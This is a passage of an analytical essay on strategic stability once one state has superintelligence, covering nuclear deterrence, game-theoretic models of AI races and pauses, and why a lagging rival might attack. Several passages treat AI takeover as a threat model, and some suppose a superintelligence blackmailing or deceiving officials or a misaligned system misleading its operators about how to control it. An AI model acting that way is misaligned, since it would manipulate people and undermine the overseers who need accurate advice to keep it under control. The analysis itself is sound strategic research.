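Most of these defences take time, and a leader in AI might act before they are ready. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a window of vulnerability opens if AI progress becomes a military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. As a partial precedent, he said that from the 1960s to the 1980s the United States was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realise, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter and change how it used them. That advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible.

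The laggard might not know that a window had opened. Rivals would see large numbers of new satellites, underwater sensors and interceptors, and could respond while the leader was still building them. Better analysis of data the leader already had would be much harder to detect. Winter-Levy thinks armed forces would still need to test the new methods, rewrite doctrine and persuade political leaders, though he says nobody can know how long this would take. Lalwani accepts that a very fast advance could change their conclusion, and wants governments to take the possibility seriously even if they consider it unlikely.

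Institutional delays also slow the defender, because a laggard has to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out. Within days it could cover roads with netting or move its launchers more often, but building new submarines would take years. The danger is therefore greatest when the leader's intelligence analysis improves suddenly and it already has enough accurate weapons to act on the results.

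Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives a reason the danger might outlast such a window. Pimpale argues that deterrence has survived mainly because defeating a nuclear arsenal costs far more than enlarging it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the contest. A side with a lead in AI could reverse this ratio by having AI do most of its engineering, and its rival would then go bankrupt trying to keep up. Pimpale does not assume superintelligence, but expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s.

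In Pimpale's example, though, the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would only make it as expensive as the missile, and decoys are cheaper than missiles. According to company accounts in the article, research, development and administration make up between about half and 70 percent of spending at two rocket companies. If all of that became free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, so most of a tenfold saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale argues that many parts are expensive only because engineers test and redesign them in small numbers. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

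A superintelligence could presumably cut costs further than the AI in Pimpale's forecast did, but building the first large batch of satellites and interceptors would still take long enough for the weaker side to notice before it was finished.

### Getting around the weapons

The side with the leading AI might not need to disable the other side's missiles if it could influence the people who would order their use. It might persuade or blackmail officials, or turn a population against its government. Fearon isn't sure what anyone could do about an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, and says nuclear deterrence might not be among the five biggest problems in that case.

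Deception is a less extreme possibility. Geist told KBIA that some nuclear wars are winnable if the victim allows it, for example if a president mistakes a real attack for a false alarm and does not retaliate until it is too late. His main worry is that AI is becoming more useful for deception. In 2023 he thought that tricking two great powers into attacking each other would remain difficult for the time being, because of how they confirm that an attack is under way, but this offers little reassurance about what a superintelligence could do.

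Deception can also help the weaker side. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, describes Geist's suggestion that AI could serve as a "fog of war machine" that would be better at hiding forces than at finding them.

Winter-Levy agrees that new technologies might allow a state to get around nuclear weapons. But he told 80,000 Hours that economic sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks have a very mixed record of coercing nuclear-armed states. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they cannot make it give way on what it cares about most. The economic comparison probably still applies between superintelligence and a takeover. The record of information campaigns is weaker evidence, because people designed all of them and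 a superintelligence might design far better ones.

Weisiger doubts that any wording could persuade officials or citizens to act against their core interests and expects that people who suspected AI propaganda would resist more fiercely. That may well be true of a public campaign, but it is less reassuring about the few officials who handle a warning of attack, because the leader would need to mislead them for only about an hour.

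### How much risk a leader would accept

A leader could also decide that it doesn't need certainty. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear strategists have long disagreed about this. Supporters of mutual assured destruction say that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, think losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They also believe that a threat to escalate is more credible if the other side expects its own retaliation to be weak.

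How much damage is too much depends on the leader, the stakes and what seems likely to happen otherwise, so technology cannot settle it. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not act, because nobody could test the claim in advance and he would have to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy adds that ethics and public opinion also restrain leaders, and that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the brief American nuclear monopoly.

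Pimpale thinks the moral restraint could weaken. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, and a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Some governments have started wars they expected to kill that many. The attacker's risk would be unchanged, since a surviving submarine could still destroy its cities.

A leader's confidence in its own system might be the most important factor. Operators would find it hard to disbelieve a superintelligence about the one thing they couldn't check if it had been right about everything else.

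### When belief is enough

A laggard must decide what to do before it knows whether the leader's strike would work. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe a technology can do, whether or not they are right. Weisiger similarly expects AI to be destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate military effects. Many people are making such claims, so leaders may easily accept them.

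*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines how this kind of fear could start a war that neither side wanted, and asks whether two rational players could really fall victim to it. In Schelling's example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

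In one version of his model, the payoffs are as follows, with A's number first:

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Both prefer peace to a successful surprise, so this is another trust dilemma. Schelling then adds a probability *P* that B will attack even though it should not, through accident, irrationality or an ambition A has not recognised. Waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − 0.5*P* to A, and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − *P*), so attacking is better once *P* exceeds one half. If a successful surprise is worth 0.9 and being surprised is worth −0.9, the threshold falls to 10 percent.

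In the model, mutual fear doesn't multiply a small risk into a larger one, although Schelling had expected it to. While both probabilities are below the threshold, each side waits and the only danger is the original accident. If either probability rises above the threshold, both sides attack. A crisis could therefore look stable until a small change in one side's estimate led both to attack.

The model has two equal players, but Schelling's general rule can also be applied to a laggard facing a superintelligent leader. Suppose the laggard values peace at 1 and any war in which it fires before losing its weapons at 0. If it believes its weapons would survive a first strike, it might value being hit first at only slightly less than 0, say −0.1. It should then wait unless it thinks the chance of attack is above 91 percent. If it believes a first strike would disarm it, and values that outcome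 at −3, it should fire once it thinks the chance exceeds 25 percent. These numbers are invented, and some governments would rather be disarmed than begin a nuclear war. But the laggard's threshold falls because it believes a first strike would disarm it, even if the leader has neither the ability nor the intention to do so.

Fearon thinks a premeditated disarming strike is unlikely and is more concerned about this kind of fear in an intense crisis. A frightened laggard would probably first disperse its launchers or build more of them. It might also adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Pimpale expects such reactions well before the leader has finished any of the systems a disarming strike would require. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that driving launchers faster or letting junior commanders order a launch would make accidents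 more likely. In Schelling's terms, these precautions reduce what a laggard loses by waiting, but they also make an unintended attack more likely, and that gives the leader more reason to strike first.

Schelling saw that either side might benefit from making itself less able to launch a surprise attack. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. A leader that wanted to avoid war could do something similar by helping a laggard improve its warning system, or by not building a network of surveillance satellites. The laggard could count the leader's satellites, but it could not easily check how much the leader's superintelligence had learned from data already collected.

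## Whether the race continues after one side has superintelligence

A laggard that fears a surprise attack has an obvious reason to keep building its own superintelligence after losing the race to be first. The leader might also continue, since a stronger system could protect its lead. They would then be racing again from very unequal positions, and the leader would already have a system that people could lose control of. The main formal models of AI races end when one side wins, so their results apply to this second race only where their assumptions still hold.

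### Models of the race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was the first formal model of an AI race. In it, competing teams give up safety for speed. According to Roussel and colleagues, whose model builds on it, disaster becomes more likely as competition gets fiercer and as teams learn more about each other's progress, and the temptation to cut corners is strongest when teams are almost level. The 2016 model didn't allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning, which is a strange limit if the catastrophe might be human extinction.

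Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask why governments would choose speed. Their RAND report is about AGI, which they define as AI that can replace people in most or all tasks that matter to the economy and the military. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI first. That country receives *A*, and the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. Each chooses either baseline development or accelerated development, which neglects risk. If they choose alike, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

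If one country accelerates and its rival does not, its chance of being first rises from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is less, there are two equilibria, as in the stag hunt, and restraint can last if each country expects the other to hold back. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 20, so both countries accelerate if *c* is 10 but can hold back if *c* is 30.

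But once one country is accelerating, *c* no longer affects what the other should do. In this example, the other country gets 60 − *c* by accelerating too and 40 − *c* by holding back, so it accelerates. *c* doesn't matter here because a second reckless project is assumed to add no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change without this assumption.

In another version, the countries choose a strategy and keep to it every round until AGI arrives. Let *p* be the chance that a round passes without AGI, and let *m* be how much more a country earns per round from mutual restraint than from accelerating alone. Restraint is an equilibrium if ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] is less than *m*. If *c* is 10 and *m* is 2 in the example above, restraint is an equilibrium only while the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below about 17 percent, so cooperation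 gets harder as AGI gets closer.

The game ends when AGI exists. After that, *B* would depend partly on how much of the technology the leader decided to share.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, analyzes a series of games between the United States and China. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because, in standard theory, repetition often makes cooperation easier. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of the technology, and misalignment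 (AI pursuing goals that its makers did not intend). The two countries might then cooperate to prevent proliferation. All these risks would remain after one side had superintelligence, but so would the weapons that make the competition worse.

Katzke and Futerman, who consider the race a trust dilemma, give an example of how fragile restraint can be. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 90 percent chance of controlling it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American officials consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build, because building carries a 10 percent risk of disaster and holding back carries a 20 percent risk. Katzke and Futerman argue that both countries would still prefer an agreement under which neither builds.

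The example suggests a rule for a leader that already has superintelligence and is deciding whether to build a stronger system. If the leader considers being overtaken and losing control equally bad, it should wait whenever being overtaken is less likely.

*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) compares the race to passengers fighting over a steering wheel, who may crash long before they arrive anywhere. The race could easily continue after one side has invented superintelligence, just as the passengers could keep fighting after one of them has taken the wheel.

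### Knowingly deploying an unsafe system

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that a race can lead rational players to deploy a system they expect to leave them worse off. In the simplest version of the model, two equal players compete and the winner takes everything. A system is worth *V* to its owner if it works as intended, which happens with probability π. If it fails, each player loses *D* in the resulting catastrophe. Deployment requires an investment of *I*.

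Deploying first is worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −(1 − π)*D*, because the catastrophe would hit both players. The *D* terms cancel when the two options are compared, so a player should deploy whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π. If it ignored its rival and considered only whether deployment was worth the risk, it would wait until *V* exceeded (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

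Suppose *V* is 5, π is 0.9, *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. Deploying is worth 4.5 − 10 − 1 = −6.5, and letting the rival deploy is worth −10. The player deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss if its rival deploys first.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike is worth making only if the prize is greater than

*V** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

Here *V** is the smallest prize that would justify the strike, *I* is the cost of attacking, π is the probability of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, and *D* is the damage that retaliation would do. The table compares the two cases when *I* is 1 and *D* is 100.

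| π | Prize needed to justify a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to justify deploying AI before a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 910 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 1.1 |

If *D* rises to 1,000, the nuclear figures rise to 9,010 and 112, but the AI figures stay the same. A state that does not launch a first strike keeps the peace and avoids *D*, but in Tan's model a developer that does not deploy still faces the same risk, because its rival deploys instead and exposes everyone to it.

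The nuclear formula is the same as the one for an AI developer that ignores its rival. The two cases differ only in what a player gets by waiting, which Tan assumes rather than derives.

The nuclear comparison also likens building one technology to using another. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* distinguishes the game of building nuclear weapons from the game of using them, and treats using them as a stag hunt when each side could safely retaliate but neither could safely strike first. States raced to build the bomb, even though they have avoided nuclear war since 1945. A leader with superintelligence would face both kinds of choice at once, since it could use its current system while building the next one.

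Tan's result depends on the assumption that waiting does not reduce the risk of catastrophe. To test it, let *r* be the probability that the rival deploys if the player waits. The expected loss from waiting is then *r*(1 − π)*D*, and deploying is better only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − π)*D*)/π. This is Tan's result for AI if *r* is 1 and the nuclear formula if *r* is 0. For any *r* in between, a larger *D* makes players more cautious. In the example where *V* is 5, the player should wait if it thinks the rival is less than 65 percent likely to deploy.

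Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so each player takes its rival's acceleration for granted. Abraham and colleagues model an earlier stage, when countries can still choose whether to race. A leader with superintelligence might be in neither position. If its nearest rival needed another two years to catch up, *r* would be close to zero for the next few months, and the leader would have good reason to care about *D*.

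Waiting might also make the rival's system safer. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, and a rival under less pressure might take longer. If its system then had a 95 percent chance of being safe, waiting would give the player a payoff of −5, which is better than the −6.5 from deploying.

The opposite belief, that one is more careful than one's rivals, is more dangerous. Tan calculates a "saviour premium" for players who hold it. If a player thinks its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 percent chance, going first is worth an extra 10 when *D*, the harm from a catastrophe, is 100. The player would then deploy even if the system had no other value. The greater the catastrophe it fears, the more eager it is to go first. During the interval, both sides could reason this way. The leader could say that only it had experience with superintelligence,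 and the laggard could say that the leader had been reckless to build it.

Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would barely slow the race, because it would only raise everyone's estimate of *D*. This is true if *r* is 1, but if *r* is lower, an accident with the leader's system could make both sides more cautious, unless each blamed it on the other's carelessness.

### A frontrunner that can pause

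Roussel and colleagues allow for a gap between a frontrunner and a laggard, which makes their model more useful for the interval than Tan's. In their model, each state can pause or race. A state that pauses works as safely as possible and can still win, but more slowly. A state that races goes faster, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers.

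If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. The paper measures the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for three gaps when σ is 0.1 and the loser gets nothing.

| Gap (frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice) | Frontrunner pauses although the laggard races | Laggard pauses if the frontrunner does |
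|---|---|---|
| 0 (50 percent) | if *C* is above 8.9 | if *C* is above 1.6 |
| 0.1 (73 percent) | if *C* is above 4.3 | if *C* is above 2.8 |
| 0.3 (95 percent) | whatever *C* is | if *C* is above 3.9 |

A wider gap makes it easier for the frontrunner to pause and harder to persuade the laggard to join it. With a gap of 0.3, racing raises the laggard's chance of beating a paused frontrunner from 5 to 18 percent. The laggard loses little by racing, because it was almost certain to end up with nothing anyway. If *C* is 2, two equal states are in what Roussel and colleagues call the "Trust" world, where both will pause if each believes the other will. With a gap of 0.3, the two states are in the "Subversion" world, where the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The other two worlds are "Preemption", in which both race, and "Safe Harmony", in which both pause.

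The laggard's choice also depends on how much the loser gets. If the loser kept 80 percent of the value of a safe win, a laggard with a gap of 0.3 would pause at any value of *C*. Sharing the prize has a similar effect in Tan's model. With π at 0.9, *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, promising the second player about 48 percent of the benefits would stop either player from deploying too early, though a laggard may not believe such a promise.

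Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model ends the race when one state develops superintelligence, although the loser might carry on and build its own. We could instead model a race to build the next generation of systems. The gap would then be the leader's advantage in building that generation, and there would be less uncertainty about the technology. Cutting corners makes up for a gap of 0.15 in the model, so with very little uncertainty, a leader further ahead than that could pause and still be almost certain to win.

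### A game for the interval

The same methods can apply to a leader that already has superintelligence. The leader can build a stronger system at once or pause to work on safety first. The laggard can rush to build its own system or stop. Let *t* be the chance that a rushed system leads to a takeover, whoever builds it, and *h* the chance that a laggard that rushes finishes its system during the leader's pause. *h* is smaller when the lead is longer.

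Some simplifications keep the arithmetic short. If the leader pushes on, the laggard can't finish in time. If the leader completes its pause before the laggard finishes, its next system is safe. Staying safely ahead is worth 10 to the leader and 2 to the laggard, a safe tie is worth 6 to each, and a takeover is worth −20 to each. These numbers are invented, and the game does not come from any of the papers above. With a short lead (*h* = 60 percent) and a 10 percent chance of takeover, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's number first:

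| | Laggard chases | Laggard stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pushes on** | 7, −0.2 | 7, −0.2 |
| **Leader pauses** | 6, 2.8 | 10, 2 |

If the leader pauses, the laggard does better by chasing, and if the leader pushes on, the laggard does no worse by chasing. The leader expects the laggard to chase, so it pushes on. Both would have been better off if the leader had paused and the laggard had stopped chasing.

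If the leader has a longer lead, so that *h* is 20 percent, the only payoffs that change are those for the leader pausing while the laggard chases. They become 8.7 and 2.3, and the leader now pauses even if the laggard chases. The overall chance of a takeover falls from 10 percent to 2 percent.

When the laggard is chasing, the leader should pause if *h* is less than 30*t*/(4 + 26*t*). The laggard should stop chasing a paused leader if *t* is above about 15 percent. Different values of *t* and *h* therefore produce quite different behaviour:

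| Chance that a rushed system leads to takeover | Long lead (*h* = 20 percent) | Short lead (*h* = 60 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | Leader pushes on, laggard chases | Leader pushes on, laggard chases |
| 10 percent | Leader pauses, laggard chases | Leader pushes on, laggard chases |
| 20 percent | Leader pauses, laggard stops | Leader pauses, laggard stops |

An AI takeover is most likely when the system is moderately dangerous and the lead is short. If both sides think the system is very dangerous, they stop racing and there is no takeover.

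That only works if the leader and the laggard agree about the danger. Suppose the true chance of takeover is 20 percent, but the laggard believes it is 10 percent. The leader pauses, and the laggard tries to catch up. If the lead is short, the overall chance of a takeover is 12 percent. The leader could share its estimate, but the laggard would have reason to doubt it, because the leader would benefit if the laggard stopped.

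### When a lead buys time for safety

Supporters of racing often say that a developer with a large lead can stop to test its system. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival which saw itself falling far behind might attack. They think a rival would tolerate the race only if it had a good chance of winning, and a race that close would leave no time for testing. Their argument applies while the systems are still unfinished. If the leader finished its system without being attacked, it might have a real lead that it could use to work on safety.

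In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why a developer's ability to stop matters. They borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system is below the level the developer knows how to handle. Much safety research consists of testing whether a system has passed that level, and the tests are of little use to a developer that can't stop when one has. Speed also reduces the help that AI can give with safety, because if development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI has half as long to work on it before the next one replaces it.

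Supporters of racing reply that slowing AI down may also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced AI to study and to help with their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss this argument. It is weaker after superintelligence than before, because a leader that had superintelligence could pause and use the system for safety research, and a month of such work might achieve more than years of human effort. Its operators would still need a way to check the results, because a misaligned system might give them bad advice about how to control it.

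A pause would do less for problems that require political agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better alignment would not, by itself, stop someone from misusing AI or a country losing the race from starting a war. A lead of a few weeks would probably be too short to negotiate laws and treaties.

The leader may not know how long its lead is. In the game above, when the chance of takeover is 10 percent, the leader should pause if *h* is below about 45 percent. If it thinks *h* is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent, the average is 50 percent, so it should continue, even though there is an even chance that it could have paused safely. Tan expects a leader to prioritize safety only if reliable monitoring shows that its rival is a long way from deploying, but warns that monitoring can also backfire, because a laggard that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out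 an unsafe system of its own.

A laggard could catch up overnight by stealing the leader's system. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies in 2025 were generally at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security. A company at level 5 can keep out the most capable states even when theft is their top priority, and a few months of quick fixes could not get the companies to level 4 or 5. If a laggard has a 20 percent chance of finishing its own system during the leader's pause and a separate 40 percent chance of stealing the leader's, its chance of catching up is 52 percent. That is enough to make the leader push on in the game. But the laggard could steal the next system too, so a leader worried about theft might do better to pause and spend the time on security.

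Even a long lead may run out while the risks remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a later, more powerful system might not be safe enough even if the first AGI is. The risk of misuse can also return as technology and governments change. If the leader builds ten generations of systems and each has a 2 percent chance of causing a takeover, the total risk is about 18 percent. If a leader is six months ahead and pauses for three months before the next generation, it has only three months of lead left for all later generations, unless its lead grows.

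The lead might well grow if the leader's AI is much better at AI research than the laggard's. The leader could then pause repeatedly without being overtaken. But pausing would slow the research that was extending its lead, so it could not count on the lead growing while it paused.

### Racing a rival that will race anyway

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is in nobody's self-interest. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They then change the payoffs to reflect their arguments. The payoff for mutual racing falls to 1 because it makes catastrophe more likely. The payoff for racing alone falls to 3, partly because dominance may require a very large lead. The payoff for mutual restraint rises to 5 because cooperation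 would make everyone safer.

The result is a stag hunt. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the payoffs only to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold means little.

The most serious objection is that the rival may race regardless. Most of the danger would then exist whether or not a country joined the race, so joining would add only a little risk and might save it from domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They reply that no country can be certain of this, and that racing frightens the rival and so makes it more likely to race. They also argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers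 still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were releasing many frontier models for anyone to download.

Once one side had superintelligence, it would be hard to convince the laggard that there was no race. The best outcome in the stag hunt, in which neither side builds the technology, would no longer be possible. To stop, the laggard would have to accept that the leader was ahead, an outcome worth 2 to the laggard and 10 to the leader in the game above. A government might reasonably refuse those terms, even if it agreed with everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about the dangers of racing.

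The objection is much weaker when the leader uses it. A leader cannot say that most of the danger would exist whatever it did, because it owns the most powerful system and would be the one building something stronger. If it has a long lead, it can also test whether its rival will race regardless. It could pause for a few weeks and offer the rival something in return for stopping. If the rival kept going, the leader would have lost only those few weeks.

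## Why a rival that has fallen behind might attack

A pause of a few weeks would harm the leader far more if the laggard used the time to attack. War would be a strange choice for either of them, because it kills people and destroys money and factories. The two sides could agree beforehand on whatever a war would decide, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. The political scientist James Fearon set out this puzzle in 1995 in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's answers to superintelligence. In Delaney's example, Strongland has an 80 percent chance of beating Weakville. Weakville could hand over 80 percent of the expected spoils, and both would be better off than if they fought.

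Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. They may disagree about who would win, because each has private information about its own forces and resolve and a motive to exaggerate them. Or they may face a commitment problem, where both would prefer a bargain to war but one can't bind itself to keep the bargain. He found a third reason, that the prize can't be divided, less convincing because states usually have other things to trade and could even draw lots for the prize.

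### Disagreement about who would win

The Soviet Union is said to have flown the same fighter planes over a military parade several times, so that foreign observers would overestimate how many it had. Delaney thinks AI makes it even harder to judge a rival's strength. Satellites can show how many tanks a country has and roughly how large its data centres are, but not which algorithms they run. Outsiders will know even less if developers keep their best models to themselves, although a few well-placed spies would help.

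*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. Both sides might then expect to win.

Suppose the leader and the laggard are dividing a stake worth 10, and a war would cost each of them 2. If both think the laggard has a 30 percent chance of winning, the laggard expects 3 − 2 = 1 from war and the leader expects 7 − 2 = 5. Any deal that gives the laggard between 1 and 5 is then at least as good as war for both. But if the laggard thinks its chance is 70 percent and the leader thinks it is 20 percent, the laggard will refuse anything below 5 and the leader will offer no more than 4, so no deal is possible. With these costs, bargaining fails only if the laggard's estimate of its own chance is more than 40 percentage points above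 the leader's estimate of it.

A gap this large is easier to imagine during the interval than between ordinary armies, because only the leader has seen its system work. Demonstrating the system might narrow it. Delaney thinks openness about AI capabilities would probably make war less likely, but admits that learning more about a rival might make a country more worried.

### A promise the leader cannot make

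Delaney considers the commitment problem more serious. On one reading of the war in Ukraine, Ukraine should accept some territorial losses in return for a ceasefire, but without security guarantees nothing would stop Russia from attacking again in a few years to take more. When a state breaks a treaty, other countries can normally punish it by trading less with it or refusing military cooperation. They could do little to punish a leading country with a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney thinks that if only one country develops superintelligence, it is more than 50 percent likely to gain such an advantage.

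The laggard might welcome the leader's superintelligence if it could be sure of keeping its independence and sharing in the new wealth. Delaney argues that a laggard without that assurance could have a self-interested case for war. Delaney is discussing a war to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence, and calls it pre-emptive, though it is preventive in the sense used here. The same reasoning applies after the leader has superintelligence but before it has turned it into overwhelming power.

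A worked example shows how this leads to war even when both sides agree about the facts. Suppose the stake yields one unit of value in every period, and each side values a unit in the next period at 0.9 of a unit now. The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the laggard attacks today, it has an even chance of winning the whole stream and loses *c* by fighting, so attacking is worth 5 − *c*. Splitting the stake evenly forever would be worth 5 to each side, so both would prefer that to war.

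But suppose the laggard will have no chance of winning a war from the next period onwards. The leader will then have no reason to give it anything. Before then, the leader can hand over at most the current unit, so waiting is worth at most 1 to the laggard. It attacks if 5 − *c* is greater than 1, or in other words if *c* is below 4. If *c* is 2, attacking is worth 3. The even split would still be better for both, but the laggard doesn't believe the leader would keep to it after the first period.

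Fear of nuclear retaliation could deter the laggard from attacking. A laggard that counts a nuclear strike on its cities as a loss of 50 should wait, even with *c* at 2, if it thinks attacking has more than a 4 percent chance of provoking one.

The laggard would also have less reason to attack if it expected to keep some of its power, because it would then get a share in later bargains. If it expects a fraction *s* of the stake in every later period, waiting is worth up to 1 + 9*s*.

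| Laggard's expected share of every later period | Most that waiting can be worth | Laggard attacks if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 percent | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 25 percent | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| 50 percent | 5.5 | it never attacks |

With *c* at 2, the laggard waits if it expects to keep at least 22 percent, regardless of what secures that share. An arsenal that would survive a first strike might secure it, and so might a guarantee from the leader, if the leader could make the guarantee binding.

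### How fast power shifts

The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 that commitment problems lead to war when power shifts far enough and fast enough. The rising side can keep the peace with a series of small concessions if power shifts slowly, but if too much of the shift comes in a single step, nothing it can concede now would make up for what the declining side is about to lose.

In the same example, with *c* at 2, attacking today is worth 3. Suppose the laggard's chance of winning will fall from 50 to 45 percent by the next period. If it waits, it takes today's unit and can still fight in the next period, when fighting would be worth 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. Waiting is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25, and the laggard waits. If its chance will fall to 40 percent, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and it attacks. The laggard attacks if its chance will fall by more than about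 8 percentage points in one period.

A laggard could lose everything without attacking if its decline were slow enough. If its chance of victory fell by 5 percentage points each period, it would drop from 50% to zero in ten periods, and attacking would never be better than waiting.

A period here is roughly the time two governments need to make a deal and act on it. They could complete many such deals during a shift in power that takes ten years, but perhaps none during one that takes ten weeks. A shift that fast is more likely if the leader's AI system speeds up its own improvement.

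A faster race makes the commitment problem worse, because the rival that is behind can see that its power is about to collapse and has less time to negotiate. This counts against Sarah Kreps's argument, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that a faster, more open race might be safer. She thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states don't know what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more open race would give everyone the same expectations. Openness might well reduce disagreement about who would win a war.

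### When an attack would be most tempting

An attack on an unfinished project could destroy the computers the project needs. Once the system works, the leader can copy it to other sites, use it to improve its defences and eventually build new weapons with it. By then, the rival is more certain that it has something to fear, but an attack is less likely to succeed.

A second small model combines the two effects. Suppose the laggard keeps half of the stake, a share worth 5, if the lead never becomes decisive, and loses everything if it does. A successful strike stops the lead from becoming decisive, and a failed strike changes nothing. Striking lowers the laggard's payoff by 1 whether or not it works. The expected gain from striking is 5 × (the chance that the strike works) × (the chance that the lead would otherwise become decisive) − 1. The numbers in the table are invented.

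| Stage | Chance that a strike works | Chance that the lead will become decisive, as the laggard sees it | Gain from striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is unfinished | 80 percent | 20 percent | −0.2 |
| The system works, but there are few copies and no new weapons | 50 percent | 60 percent | 0.5 |
| The leader has many copies and is arming with their help | 10 percent | 95 percent | −0.5 |

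The danger of an attack peaks early in the interval between superintelligence and an AI takeover. It would peak sooner if the rival already expected the leader to gain a decisive lead well before the superintelligent system was finished, or later if the leader was slow to spread copies of the system. A rival that didn't know about the system would have no reason to strike until it found out, and by then a strike might be hopeless.

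The laggard may not know which stage it is in. Suppose it is 80 percent sure that the lead will become decisive and thinks a strike is equally likely to have a 50 percent or a 10 percent chance of working. The average is 30 percent, and the gain from striking is 0.2. It attacks, although there is an even chance that it has already waited too long. The leader could announce that an attack would be futile, but it would want the laggard to believe this whether or not it was true, so the laggard would learn very little from the announcement alone.

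A rival that has fallen behind might bomb the leader's data centres, as Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. It might also try to cut off the leader's supply of chips from Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Losing those chips would have little effect on a system the leader already had, but it would limit how many copies the leader could run and how quickly it could build a successor.

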